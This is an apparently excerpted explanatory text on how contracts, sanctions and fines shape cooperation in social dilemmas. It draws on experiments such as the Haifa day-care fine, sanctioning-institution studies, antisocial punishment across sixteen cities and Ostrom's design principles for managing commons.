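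The game determines how large the loss must be, so the players have no terms to negotiate and only need to decide whether to sign. As with the binding pledges described earlier, nobody can lose by signing if the contract takes effect only when everyone signs.

This holds only if players can use nothing besides the contract. If she could also make her own promises, she could decline to sign, promise him 1.1 for contributing while she refuses, and get 2.9 instead of 2. Losing contracts avoid Jackson and Wilkie's problem in the same way as Varian's mechanism, by not allowing the self-serving promise.

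With more than two players, losses have an advantage over payments. In one of Fligler's examples, the first of three players gains 9 by refusing to cooperate. To deter herself, she pledges to pay the second player 10 if she refuses.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three cooperate | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| The first refuses | 16 | 5 | 3 |
| She pays the second 10 | 6 | 15 | 3 |
| The second gives 2 back | 8 | 13 | 3 |

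Refusing leaves her with 6 instead of 7, so the pledge should be large enough if the second player keeps all the money. But the second player now profits from her refusal and can return part of the money to encourage it. Both then end up better off than under full cooperation, at the third player's expense. If the 10 were destroyed instead, the second player would have nothing to return.

Fligler proves that in a Prisoner's Dilemma with any number of players, suitable losses make full cooperation the only Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium is also strong, meaning that no group of players can gain by changing their choices together, even if they share their payoffs. When players can cooperate to different degrees, the loss grows with each step away from full cooperation.

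Fligler's definition of the many-player dilemma requires that any two players gain by cooperating with each other even if nobody else does. In a public goods game, this means the marginal per capita return must be above one half. The four-player game has a return of 0.4, so it does not meet the definition, but Fligler extends the contract to a weaker definition meant for public goods games.

The contract still needs someone outside the group who can collect what a player forfeits or make sure it is destroyed. If another player could quietly keep the money, the problem in the table would return. The outsider doesn't have to decide on punishments.

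### What the models take for granted

*Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2016) lists perfectly enforceable contracts and rational parties among the conditions for Coase's argument, along with those mentioned earlier. In the paper's experiment, clear property rights had only a limited effect on efficiency, which suggests that they matter less than economists have assumed. The models in this section depend heavily on some of the other conditions.

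All of them assume that promises are enforceable. The driver who promises 20 never expects to pay it, but her promise works only if she could be made to pay, so a player who has only 5 can't credibly promise 20.

These payment schemes also assume that a court or mediator can observe the players' choices. A payment for the other player's contribution requires evidence of only that player's conduct, while Jackson and Wilkie's promises require evidence of everyone's. The number of outcomes those promises must cover also grows quickly with the number of players. With two choices each, four players have 16 possible outcomes and twenty players have more than a million. Liu and colleagues avoid this by letting each payment depend only on what its recipient does.

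Side payments also require payoffs that players can transfer to one another, as when they pledge shares of their earnings. A losing contract requires only that a player be able to give up something she values.

The last assumption is that players know one another's preferences. When she offers 1.1 for each contribution, she assumes that he loses exactly 1 by contributing alone. If he loses 1.5, he refuses and she gets nothing. He may also resent a deal that gives her 2.9 and him 0.1, and give up his 0.1 to spoil it, much as people turn down insulting offers in other games. Self-serving promises may therefore be less profitable among real people than in theory. Losing contracts require less knowledge of preferences, since any loss larger than the gain from refusing is enough. A pledge of 10 deters as well as a pledge of 2.5, although it makes the loss from an accidental refusal much larger.

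## Who pays for the change and who agrees to it

Someone must collect what players forfeit under Fligler's contract, and a village that fines trespassers needs detectives. When group members punish one another, each punisher gives up some of their own payoff, while everyone benefits if free riders start cooperating. A system of sanctions is therefore itself a public good. Someone who benefits from it without contributing to it is a second-order free rider.

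### The second-order game

Suppose two members of a group can each punish free riders. A member who punishes gives up 3 and reduces free riding by enough to benefit both members by 2 each.

| | Other punishes | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Punishes** | 1, 1 | -1, 2 |
| **Does not** | 2, -1 | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with greed and fear both equal to 1. Self-interested members leave the punishing to each other, so nobody punishes, and the original dilemma returns.

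Group size affects how serious the problem is. In the four-player public goods game, a free rider gains 12 by keeping her 20 tokens. In the sixteen-player version, where a token returns only 0.1, she gains 18. The figures below assume that 1 token spent on punishment takes 3 from her.

| | 4 players | 16 players |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cancelling the free rider's gain | 4 | 6 |
| Gain to each other player per round if she reforms | 8 | 2 |

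With four players, a lone punisher recovers the cost of punishing in one round. The only difficulty is that each player would rather someone else did the punishing, as in Chicken. With sixteen players, a lone punisher needs three rounds to break even, although the other fifteen together gain 30 in the first round.

Successful punishment creates a further problem. When nobody free rides, nobody has to punish, so members who would never punish do as well as those who would, and others can't tell them apart. Members unwilling to punish can then become common without anyone noticing, until free riding is safe again.

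### Punishing those who do not punish

A penalty of more than 1 for failing to punish would make punishing dominant in the game above. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1986) tried this idea in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*. He simulated 20 players who differed in boldness and vengefulness. Bolder players were more willing to defect, and more vengeful players were more likely to punish a defection they saw. When a player defected, that player gained 3 and each of the others lost 1. When a player punished a defector, the punisher lost 2 and the defector lost 9. More successful players had more offspring in the next generation.

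When players in Axelrod's model could punish only defectors, vengefulness tended to die out because punishing lowered the punisher's own payoff, and the norm against defecting was unstable. Axelrod then added a "metanorm", which let players also punish anyone who had seen a defection and ignored it. In all five runs with the metanorm, the players ended up vengeful and rarely defected.

But punishing non-punishers also lowers the punisher's own payoff. Axelrod's simulation avoids this problem by assuming that a single trait governs both kinds of punishment. A player who punished defectors but not non-punishers would get a higher payoff, but the model has no such player. The metanorm also needs a fairly vengeful population at the start. When José Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt the simulation in 2005, they could get the opposite result by running it longer or slightly changing some parameters.

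The regress may matter less than it seems, because the amounts shrink at each level. If punishing costs the punisher a third of what it takes from the target, cancelling a non-punisher's gain of 1 costs about a third. Cancelling the third that someone else saves by skipping that punishment costs about a ninth. Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd argued in 2001 that because the temptation not to punish falls at each level, even a weak tendency to copy the majority could overcome it.

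### A common fund

Members can also pay in advance into a fund that finances punishment. The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi (1986) studied this in *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good*. His players, in groups of four, could give money to a common good and to a punishment fund. The member who gave least to the common good then lost an amount that depended on the size of the fund. Players paid into the fund, and cooperation rose.

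Yamagishi argues that many people would like to cooperate but expect others to exploit them. Contributing to the common good doesn't protect them from that, but paying for sanctions does, because sanctions change what the others do. This explains why people might want a sanction fund, but a self-interested member would still prefer the others to pay for it.

Suppose the four players of the public goods game each pay 2 tokens into a fund before every round, and all then contribute fully to the project. Each ends with 30 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. A member who contributes to the project but doesn't pay into the fund ends with 32. To deter her, the fund must also impose a penalty of more than 2 tokens for not paying into it.

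In *Social Learning Promotes Institutions for Governing the Commons*, Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010) modeled players who copy successful behavior. If a punishment fund penalizes only those who give nothing to the common good, individual punishers do better than people who pay into the fund. If it also penalizes those who don't pay into it, punishment through the fund prevails. When everyone contributes to the common good, people who avoid the expense of punishing would normally go unnoticed, but the fund exposes them because payments are due before the round starts.

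Members pay into a punishment fund every round, even if there is nobody to punish. Laboratory experiments have partly confirmed the prediction. Players settled on a fund only when it also punished people who had not paid into it, but individual punishment lasted longer than expected.

### Punishing only if others join

A would-be punisher can avoid the -1 in the second-order game by waiting until others will punish with her. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) modelled players who first give up a small amount of payoff to signal that they are willing to punish, then punish only if enough others have signalled too. The model also assumes that several people punishing someone together lose less in total than one person punishing alone.

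The sixteen-player game shows why this helps, even without that saving. Cancelling a free rider's gain costs 6 in total. If six members share the cost, each pays 1 and gains 2 in the first round after the free rider reforms. Suppose they punish only if at least six are willing, and exactly six are. If one withdraws, the punishment doesn't happen. She saves 1 but loses the gain of 2, so she stays in. But if seven are willing, any one of them can withdraw without losing that gain, because six remain.

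A group can therefore end up with just enough punishers and nine other members who benefit without helping to punish. The system survives this second-order free riding, but it is still vulnerable to a member who signals and then does nothing. She avoids her share of the burden unless the others can identify her and respond. In the model, punishers can spread from small numbers only if they meet one another somewhat more often than by chance.

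### People who punish at a loss

Some people punish even if they gain nothing materially from it, as Fehr and Gächter's players did in groups that changed every round. If a member gets satisfaction worth more than 1 from punishing, then punishing is a dominant strategy for that member in the second-order game.

A group doesn't need many people who are willing to punish. In the experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach described below, only about 22 percent of high contributors punished low contributors, yet contributions rose almost to the maximum. But the desire to punish doesn't always help the group. In Kamei and Tabero's experiment, emotion also led people to retaliate against those who had punished them.

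### Agreeing on fines

These answers explain how sanctions might survive once they exist, but not whether people would choose them. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) was among the first papers to test this. Players repeatedly divided tokens between a shared resource and a safe outside investment. The more they all put into the resource, the less it returned. The researchers compared talk alone, sanctions alone, and talk combined with sanctions.

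*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports that groups with neither earned 37 percent of the maximum available from the resource when each member had 10 tokens. With 25 tokens each, they earned -3 percent, slightly worse than if they had left the resource alone.

In the most relevant condition, groups with 25 tokens per player met face to face and then decided whether to have fines, how large to make them, and how much each member should invest. Four of the six groups adopted fines. They earned 93 percent of the maximum and broke their agreements in 4 percent of decisions. The other two groups earned 56 percent of the maximum and broke their agreements in 42 percent of decisions.

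Six groups is a very small sample, and those that agreed on fines may have been more cooperative anyway. The effect of the fines is also hard to separate from that of the discussion that produced them. A later experiment with a similar kind of resource, *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that informal agreements raised cooperation but peer punishment did not, whether or not players could also make agreements. The agreement may therefore have contributed more to cooperation than the fines did.

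### Moving to a group with sanctions

A person who can't persuade her group to adopt sanctions may be able to join one that has them. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) gave people this choice in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*. The 84 participants played in sets of 12 for 30 rounds. In each round, they chose a group with sanctions or one without, then played a public goods game with the others in that group. Everyone received 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and then another 20. In the group with sanctions, members could use the second 20 to reward or punish each other. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took away 3.

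Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, give the original results alongside their own replication.

| Original experiment | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing it, first round | 37% | 63% |
| Share choosing it, last round | 93% | 7% |
| Average contribution, last round | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| Average earnings, first round | 39.2 | 44.3 |
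| Average earnings, last round | 51.4 | 41.9 |

At first, most people avoided sanctions, and those who chose them earned less. By the last round, those with sanctions earned almost 52, the maximum a group can reach when everyone contributes everything and nobody spends anything on punishment. Participants saw the results from both groups after every round, so they didn't have to predict what sanctions would do.

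Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries. In five of the seven laboratories, the results met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance: at least three quarters of participants chose sanctions in the last round, and those who did contributed and earned more. In Oxford, only 64 percent chose sanctions, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the difference in earnings was too small to rule out chance. Unlike in the original experiment, more than half of participants in every laboratory chose sanctions from the first round.

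The early losses may be avoidable. In *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation*, Fehr and Williams (2018) let people move between groups with different sanctions and try to agree on what members ought to do. Beneficial sanctioning emerged quickly and required little costly punishment.

Moving is easier than reforming because people can move without anyone else's consent. It also sorts people, since those who dislike being punished can stay away. Residents of a polluted city or users of a single fishery usually can't choose between two versions of their dilemma.

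### When participants invent the rules

In these experiments, the researchers decided which sanctions were available. Rockenbach and Wolff (2016), in *Designing Institutions for Social Dilemmas*, let participants write their own rules. They recruited 24 economics students at the University of Erfurt for a 70-day seminar course. The students first played the four-player public goods game for 25 rounds. Then, in six teams of four, they designed rules for the game, saw how other students played under them, and revised them. Over four tournaments, the teams produced 24 sets of rules. The students' grades depended largely on how efficient their rules were.

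Players had to give up points for every rule they played under. Forcing everyone to contribute fully took 1,200 points, exactly what a group could gain from full cooperation. The designers therefore had to consider whether a rule was worth the points.

All six sets of rules in the first tournament punished low contributors or redistributed money away from them. In the last tournament, only three of the six did, and all three redistributed the money instead of destroying it. One team let players who had given more than 14 tokens decide how to divide the cost of the rules among the others. Free riders then paid for the system that restrained them, which also dealt with second-order free riding.

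Only two of the 24 rule sets let players punish one another directly. The designers preferred automatic penalties, and about two thirds of the sets hid how much each player gave. More than half used moral appeals or a story, such as one that described the common project as a school in Afghanistan. The players knew the story had nothing to do with the game, but rule sets with appeals or other communication still tended to be more efficient in the first three tournaments.

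One team's experience shows the danger of a large threat. The team didn't tell players about contributions and threatened the lowest contributor with a severe penalty if the group gave less than 834 tokens over the game. The group gave 1,271. The team then doubled the target to 1,667. The next group fell 120 tokens short, so the penalty took effect and efficiency collapsed.

The move away from punishment is suggestive, but the experiment's conditions favoured it. Rockenbach and Wolff did not allow rules that removed the dilemma, and they excluded two sets of rules from their analysis for doing so. Teams therefore could not use penalties large enough to make contributing the dominant strategy, which worked well for Putterman and colleagues' groups. With six teams, the study can show what rules people think of, but it is too small to establish which work best.

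### Why voters may reject a good reform

In *The Demand for Bad Policy When Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects*, Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018) gave people a choice between a Prisoner's Dilemma and a version with taxes that made cooperation the dominant strategy, and a majority chose the Prisoner's Dilemma.

*A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy* (Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti, 2026) used the same payoffs and added two reforms. The 1,104 participants in Valencia played the dilemma for five rounds. In the main conditions, they then chose which game to play for the next five, and for each set of six participants, one randomly selected person's choice determined the game. The table gives a player's payoffs under each option.

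| | Both cooperate | She cooperates alone | She refuses alone | Both refuse | Chose the reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reform | 9 | 3 | 11 | 5 | |
| Tax | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 27.5% |
| Tax and priority | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 41.7% |
| Priority only | 9 | 11 | 3 | 5 | 70% |

The tax takes 1 from a player who cooperates and 4 from one who refuses. It lowers every payoff, so anyone who thinks others will carry on as before expects only a loss. But cooperating is now dominant, and self-interested players each get 8 instead of 5. This gain is an equilibrium effect, meaning it comes from people adjusting to the new payoffs and to one another.

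Suppose a voter would refuse without the tax and cooperate with it. If she expects a share *q* of others to cooperate without the tax and a share *r* to cooperate with it, her expected payoff is 5 + 6*q* without the tax and 2 + 6*r* with it. She expects to gain from the tax only if *r* - *q* is more than one half, which means she must believe it will raise cooperation among the others by more than 50 percentage points.

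The tax raised cooperation by about 53 to 75 percentage points, depending on the round, when a coin toss decided which game people played. Participants who expected less cooperation under the tax were more likely to vote against it, which is consistent with this explanation. Many also overestimated how much people would cooperate without the tax.

In *Cognitive Abilities and the Demand for Bad Policy*, Nunnari, Proto and Rustichini (2025) studied the same mistake in a representative sample of the British population. Ghidoni and colleagues report that support for efficient reforms in that experiment rose with people's cognitive ability and with their confidence that others would understand the reform and adjust to it. A voter can understand a reform and still reject it because she doubts that other people understand it.

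The two other reforms are designed for such voters. If one player cooperates and the other refuses, a "priority" policy takes money from the one who refused and gives it to the cooperator. The paper compares this to giving registered organ donors priority on the waiting list. If everyone registers, nobody has an advantage, but there are more organs for all. A voter who expects to be the only cooperator expects to get 2 under the tax, less than the 5 from mutual refusal, but 11 under the priority policy alone. As with the compensation for lone contributors described earlier, nobody receives the payment if everyone cooperates.

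Combining priority with the tax was less popular, perhaps because of the payoffs. Under the combined reform, a voter who expects to cooperate alone would get 7, which beats 5 + 6*q* only if she thinks fewer than a third of people cooperate without the reform. With only priority, she would get 11, which is at least as good as 5 + 6*q* whatever she believes about *q*.

Like these voters, most people in Gürerk and colleagues' experiment began by avoiding sanctions. They changed their minds after watching both groups, whereas voters in Valencia had to choose before anyone had tried the reform. When the Valencia voters voted again after five more rounds, support for both reforms that included a tax had risen. A trial period might therefore win over some opponents, although the trial itself would need approval.

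### Unequal gains and the power to block

So far every player has gained equally from the reform. Suppose instead that one member of the four-player public goods group lives far from the project, so each token contributed returns 0.1 to her and 0.4 to each of the others. If everyone contributes 20 tokens, the three neighbours get 32 each and she gets 8. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. Full contribution therefore raises the group's total from 80 to 104 but leaves her 12 worse off.

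If a majority can impose a penalty that makes everyone contribute, the three neighbours will outvote her. If the decision must be unanimous, she will veto it unless they pay her at least 12. They gain 36 between them, so they can afford this, but she may hold out for nearly all of it. They could also exempt her. The three would then contribute alone and get 24 each, while she would get 26 and have no reason to object. The exemption costs the group 6 tokens compared with full contribution, but avoids an argument over compensation. The Montreal Protocol used both methods, giving developing countries ten extra years to comply and later paying their costs.

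Uncertainty about who will gain can also block a reform. Ghidoni and colleagues cite a 1991 model of this by Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik. In a small example of the model, 40 of 100 voters know they will each gain 3 units from a reform. Among the other 60, 20 will also gain 3 and 40 will lose 2, but none of them knows which group she is in. Each of the 60 expects to lose a third of a unit, so they vote the reform down, even though 60 of the 100 voters would have gained and the net gain would have been 100 units.

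A veto protects people like the distant member, but it also lets anyone who misjudges the reform block it. If five people voted independently, at the rates of support found in Valencia, each reform would have the following chance of being adopted.

| Reform | At least three of five agree | All five agree |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | 13% | 0.2% |
| Tax and priority | 35% | 1.3% |
| Priority only | 84% | 17% |

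All five would gain from any of these reforms if everyone adjusted to it, but under a unanimity rule even the most popular reform would fail about five times in six.

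## How social context decides whether a change works

The thresholds in earlier sections assume that a penalty only lowers the payoff from refusing to cooperate. But people also draw conclusions from a penalty, such as who wanted it, how others must be behaving, and whether paying it excuses the refusal. The same change in material payoffs can therefore raise cooperation in one setting and lower it in another, and a group can be disappointed by a reform it agreed on and paid for.

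### The day-care fine

The best-known example is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. The contract with parents did not mention lateness. For four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late, added to the monthly bill. After twelve weeks, the centres withdrew the fine without explanation.

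| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | With the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

A centre had about 34 children, or roughly 170 pick-ups a week, so the share of late ones doubled from about 5 to 10 percent. It stayed high after the fine ended. (The further rise in the last four weeks could easily be due to chance.)

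Gneezy and Rustichini later ran a similar study in ten centres, with changes suggested by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, including that he could phone the managers and ask about it. According to *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), lateness again rose when the fine began, and this time it clearly rose further when the fine ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. The first assumes that parents are entirely selfish. Suppose a parent values an extra half hour at 15 shekels, but thinks there is a one-in-fifty chance that the owner will respond to lateness by excluding her child, which she would pay 1,500 shekels to avoid. Her expected loss from being late is 30 shekels, so she arrives on time. When the owner announces a fine of 10 shekels, the parent infers that the owner is mild and will do nothing worse. Her expected loss falls to 10 shekels, and she starts coming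 late. Ending the fine doesn't make the owner seem stricter, so the parent keeps coming late.

The other explanation is that the fine changed which norm applied. Parents had seen the waiting teacher as doing them a favour, which they ought not to abuse, but with the fine they saw themselves as buying a service they could use as much as they liked. The price was reasonable, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents rarely came more than half an hour late. Removing the fine might have restored the old norm, but lateness stayed high. To explain this, the researchers have to add a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity." They conclude that their data can't rule out either explanation.

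A French town got the opposite result. From January 2013, Asnières-sur-Seine fined parents who collected their children late from its 32 after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. They point to three differences from Haifa:

- The town consulted parents and staff before introducing the fine.
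- It justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused the staff, and not by the expense.
- The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort.

The threat of exclusion is especially relevant to the first explanation of the Haifa result, because parents learned from it that a fine was not the worst that could happen. However, the three differences occurred together, so the comparison can't show which mattered. Lateness in the French town was also rare to begin with, at about 0.6 percent of pick-ups, and other changes could have affected the difference between one year and the next.

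### Adding crowding out to the threshold

An incentive can reduce people's willingness to cooperate for its own sake (crowding out) or increase it (crowding in). Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, reviewed 50 experiments on both effects. In their model, an incentive can change people's other motives, partly by being there at all (a categorical effect) and partly in proportion to its size (a marginal effect). They point out that economists usually assume instead that incentives and other motives simply add up.

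Applied to a fine *f* on a player whose existing motive to contribute is worth *v*, the model gives her a total reason to contribute of

*f* + *v* × (1 + *c* + *mf*),

where *c* is the categorical effect and *m* the marginal effect. Both are negative if the fine crowds out her motive, and positive if it crowds it in. She contributes if the total exceeds her material gain from refusing.

Suppose she gains 3 in money by refusing when the other player contributes, but she has a sense of duty worth 1. Her net gain from refusing is then 2, as in the contribution game, so by the earlier rule a fine of 2.5 should be enough.

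| Effect of a fine of 2.5 on her sense of duty | Sense of duty | Duty plus fine | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.5 | Contributes |
| Removes 1 unit | 0 | 2.5 | Refuses |
| Adds 1 unit | 2 | 4.5 | Contributes |

The fine has to exceed her net gain from refusing plus the strength of any motive it removes, which here is 2 + 1 = 3. A fine above 3 is larger than her entire material gain, so it works even if it destroys her sense of duty. It can fail only if she resents it so much that she would accept a material loss to defy it.

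Small fines are therefore riskier than large ones. Someone whose sense of duty is worth 3.2 contributes without a fine. If a fine of 0.5 reduces that sense of duty by 1, her total reason to contribute falls to 2.7, and she stops. The same fine can't make a player less cooperative if she had no sense of duty to lose.

Several experiments in Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's review support this last point: crowding out was greatest among people with the strongest initial motives. In a donation experiment, Lancker et al. (2025) found it strongest among the more generous donors and people of higher socio-economic status. The second Haifa study is harder to fit to this pattern, because lateness rose most in families that had often been late already. Those families may have had more use for the extra time.

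An incentive can also crowd out other motives and still increase cooperation. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite an experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala (2008), in which 192 German students played a public goods game with a bonus for the highest contributor. The payoffs gave even selfish players a reason to contribute something.

| Bonus | Predicted contribution of selfish players | Actual contribution | Difference |
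|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 37.0 | 12.0 |
| 12 | 30 | 38.3 | 8.3 |
| 60 | 50 | 53.1 | 3.1 |

The large bonus raised contributions, but it also replaced about three quarters of voluntary giving. Players gave 12 units more than self-interest required when there was no bonus, and only 3 more when the bonus was large. To detect this kind of crowding out, researchers need to know what selfish players would have done, and Bowles and Polanía-Reyes complain that many experiments don't establish that baseline.

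### What people infer from an incentive

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe several ways incentives can affect motives. One is that people learn something about whoever chose the incentive. In a 2003 experiment by Fehr and Rockenbach, an investor sent money to a trustee, the experimenter tripled it, and the trustee decided how much to send back. Investors could threaten to fine a trustee who returned too little. Trustees returned less to investors who made the threat, especially if they also demanded a large share. Trustees returned the most to investors who could have made the threat and chose not to. Only a third of investors withheld the threat, but they earned 50 percent more than those who made it.

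People also use incentives to judge what kind of situation they are in. In another experiment, people were less willing to help a stranger load a sofa into a van for a small payment than for nothing, though a moderate payment made them more willing. A payment can also make a good deed harder to recognize as one. When researchers offered Swedish students money to become blood donors, the share of women willing to do so fell from 52 to 30 percent. The share recovered when they could give the payment to charity. The offer had no effect on men.

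A third possibility is that people dislike feeling controlled. Children under two eagerly helped an adult reach an object, but after they had received a toy for helping, they helped 40 percent less often. Adults may react more angrily. In December 2001, the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with 15 days a year. The number of firefighters calling in sick at Christmas and New Year rose tenfold, and the commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses. The next year, they took 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432, though the cancelled bonuses, rather than the new limit, may have caused much of that rise.

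These reactions could fade when the incentive ends, but a slower process might not. If a city pays people to help their neighbours, onlookers can't tell who would have helped for free, and may conclude that few would. This gives people who cooperate only when they expect others to cooperate less reason to do so. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes consider crowding out that lasts after an incentive ends consistent with this kind of learning. The Haifa result is an example, although the selfish parents described above would have behaved the same way.

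Incentives can also strengthen, or "crowd in", people's motives to cooperate. In a 2004 experiment by Juan Camilo Cardenas, Colombian villagers shared an imaginary resource much like the forests and fisheries they used. Without a fine, they took 44 percent less than selfish players would have taken. With a small fine, they took 55 percent less than selfish players facing that fine would have, so their restraint had grown. A larger fine made almost no further difference. Cardenas thinks the fine mainly reminded people that overuse harmed everyone.

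An earlier experiment he ran with two colleagues, also with rural Colombians, found the opposite. A fine backed by occasional inspections made people behave more selfishly, and in the longer run it did not reduce overuse. The games and the people were similar, so nobody could have predicted either result from the payoffs alone.

Of the 50 experiments in the review, 31 percent showed some crowding in. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes believe that crowding out is more common, but warn that their figures don't show how often it happens outside the laboratory. Nearly all the experiments involved social dilemmas or sharing, where people had other motives that incentives could weaken. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* notes that early studies often found crowding out, while later work finds that incentives often succeed and are worth what they cost. Its larger concern is that people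 who receive an incentive for one good deed may do less of another.

The risk seems greatest when an incentive ends. Payments to landowners for protecting forests or water supplies usually run for a fixed period, and Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025) say in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* that research is mixed on whether these payments undermine conservation. The economist Rachel Kranton argues in *The Devil is in the Details* (2017) that most studies show that incentives sometimes make things worse, but not why. She thinks economists need to study local norms, because a payment can mean different things in different societies.

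### Punishment in sixteen cities

How group members punish each other also depends on local norms. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) compared how 1,120 students in 16 cities played the four-player public goods game described earlier. Each group played ten rounds without punishment and ten in which players could spend the usual 1 token to take 3 from someone else.

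The next table shows the four cities where punishment raised contributions most and the four where it raised them least.

| Average contribution out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

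Punishment raised contributions in 11 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them, and made no clear difference in the other five. It also widened the gap between the most and least cooperative cities, from 6.6 tokens without punishment to 12.3 with it.

The cities differed only slightly in how harshly players punished free riders. They differed much more in "antisocial punishment", which means punishing people who gave at least as much as the punisher. In some cities, players punished these people as harshly as they punished free riders. Players contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment.

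The payoffs in the public goods game help to explain why. A player gains 12 tokens by keeping all 20 rather than contributing them. If free riders lose 15 tokens to punishment and contributors lose none, contributing leaves a player better off. If contributors also lose 6, free riders lose only 9 more than contributors, which is less than the 12 they gain, so keeping the tokens is again the better choice. In line with this, low contributors who had been punished raised their contributions least in the cities with the most antisocial punishment.

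Revenge probably explains some of the punishment of cooperators. Players did not know who had punished them, but high contributors were the obvious suspects, and across the cities players who had just been punished were more likely to punish cooperators. Herrmann and colleagues mention other possible motives, including resentment of people whose generosity makes others look bad, a desire to dominate and hostility to strangers.

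They also found that in countries where survey respondents condemned tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging more strongly, students punished free riders more and cooperators less. Students also punished cooperators less in countries with a stronger rule of law, meaning that people there trust and obey the police, courts and contracts more.

The researchers suggest that informal punishment and strong courts support each other, because people who trust the law have less need for revenge. *Macro-Level Institutions and Micro-Level Economic Behavior* (2024), which combines data from 1,126 experiments in 51 countries, similarly finds more prosocial behavior where government is more effective.

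### Trust and the effect of punishment

Punishment could plausibly work better in either trusting or distrustful societies. It may help more where people distrust one another, because they may need the threat of punishment before they believe that others will contribute. Where people trust one another, most may cooperate anyway, so punishment would use up resources without raising cooperation much. But trusting people may also respond better to being punished. They may see the punisher as defending the group, feel guilty and reform, while distrustful people may see an attack and retaliate.

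Balliet and Van Lange (2013), in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation*, tested these arguments with 83 studies of 7,361 people in 18 societies. They measured a society's trust by the share of survey respondents who said that most people can be trusted. Punishment raised cooperation more in societies with higher trust. The result held when they controlled for features of the experiments and for national wealth, democracy and several other differences between societies, though they never controlled for all of these at once.

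Trust alone explained only 11 percent of the variation in the effect of punishment, and some countries don't fit the pattern. Saudi Arabia and the Netherlands had almost the same trust score, but punishment had an effect of 1.76 standard deviations in the Netherlands and -0.15 in Saudi Arabia.

The evidence is also limited because the analysis has many participants but only 18 values of trust, one per country. Twelve of the countries contributed a single estimate each, and ten of those estimates come from the sixteen-city experiment, so the meta-analysis is far from independent of that experiment. Studies that found no effect may also have gone unpublished. When Balliet and Van Lange adjusted for this, the average effect of punishment fell from 0.77 to 0.57.

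In national comparisons, it is also hard to separate the effects of trust, wealth, equality and competitive markets, because they tend to occur together and researchers can't assign them to countries at random. Effective punishment might also produce trust, as Balliet and Van Lange acknowledge. Most participants were students, who may not resemble other people in their country, and people in different countries may think of different groups when asked whether "most people" can be trusted.

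Broad labels for societies are even less reliable. The economist Herbert Gintis linked low antisocial punishment to democracy, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China had little antisocial punishment despite scoring poorly on measures of democracy.

Societies may differ less in how much people cooperate than these studies imply. *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation*, a much larger meta-analysis by Spadaro, Graf and colleagues of experiments in 70 societies, found very little variation in how much strangers cooperate after accounting for differences between the experiments. This can be consistent with the sixteen-city study, where the cities differed much less without punishment than with it. People in different places may start with similar levels of cooperation but respond differently to the same sanction.

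### Ostrom's design principles

Laboratory groups last an hour or two, but some villages have managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom compared such long-lasting arrangements with others that had failed or were fragile. The rules of the successful ones differed greatly from one another, so she looked for features they shared and described eight "design principles".

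| Principle | Main effect on payoffs or beliefs |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Members receive the benefits of their own restraint |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with benefits in proportion to burdens | Fewer members lose by complying |
| A say in the rules for most people they affect | Rules use local knowledge and seem fairer |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Offenders expect detection, and others expect compliance |
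| Graduated sanctions | Repeat offenders lose more than people who slip once |
| Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes | Misunderstandings are less likely to become feuds |
| Government recognition of the users' right to organize | Offenders can't escape the rules by appealing to officials |
| For large systems, small units within larger ones | Neighbours can monitor each other, and larger units handle wider problems |

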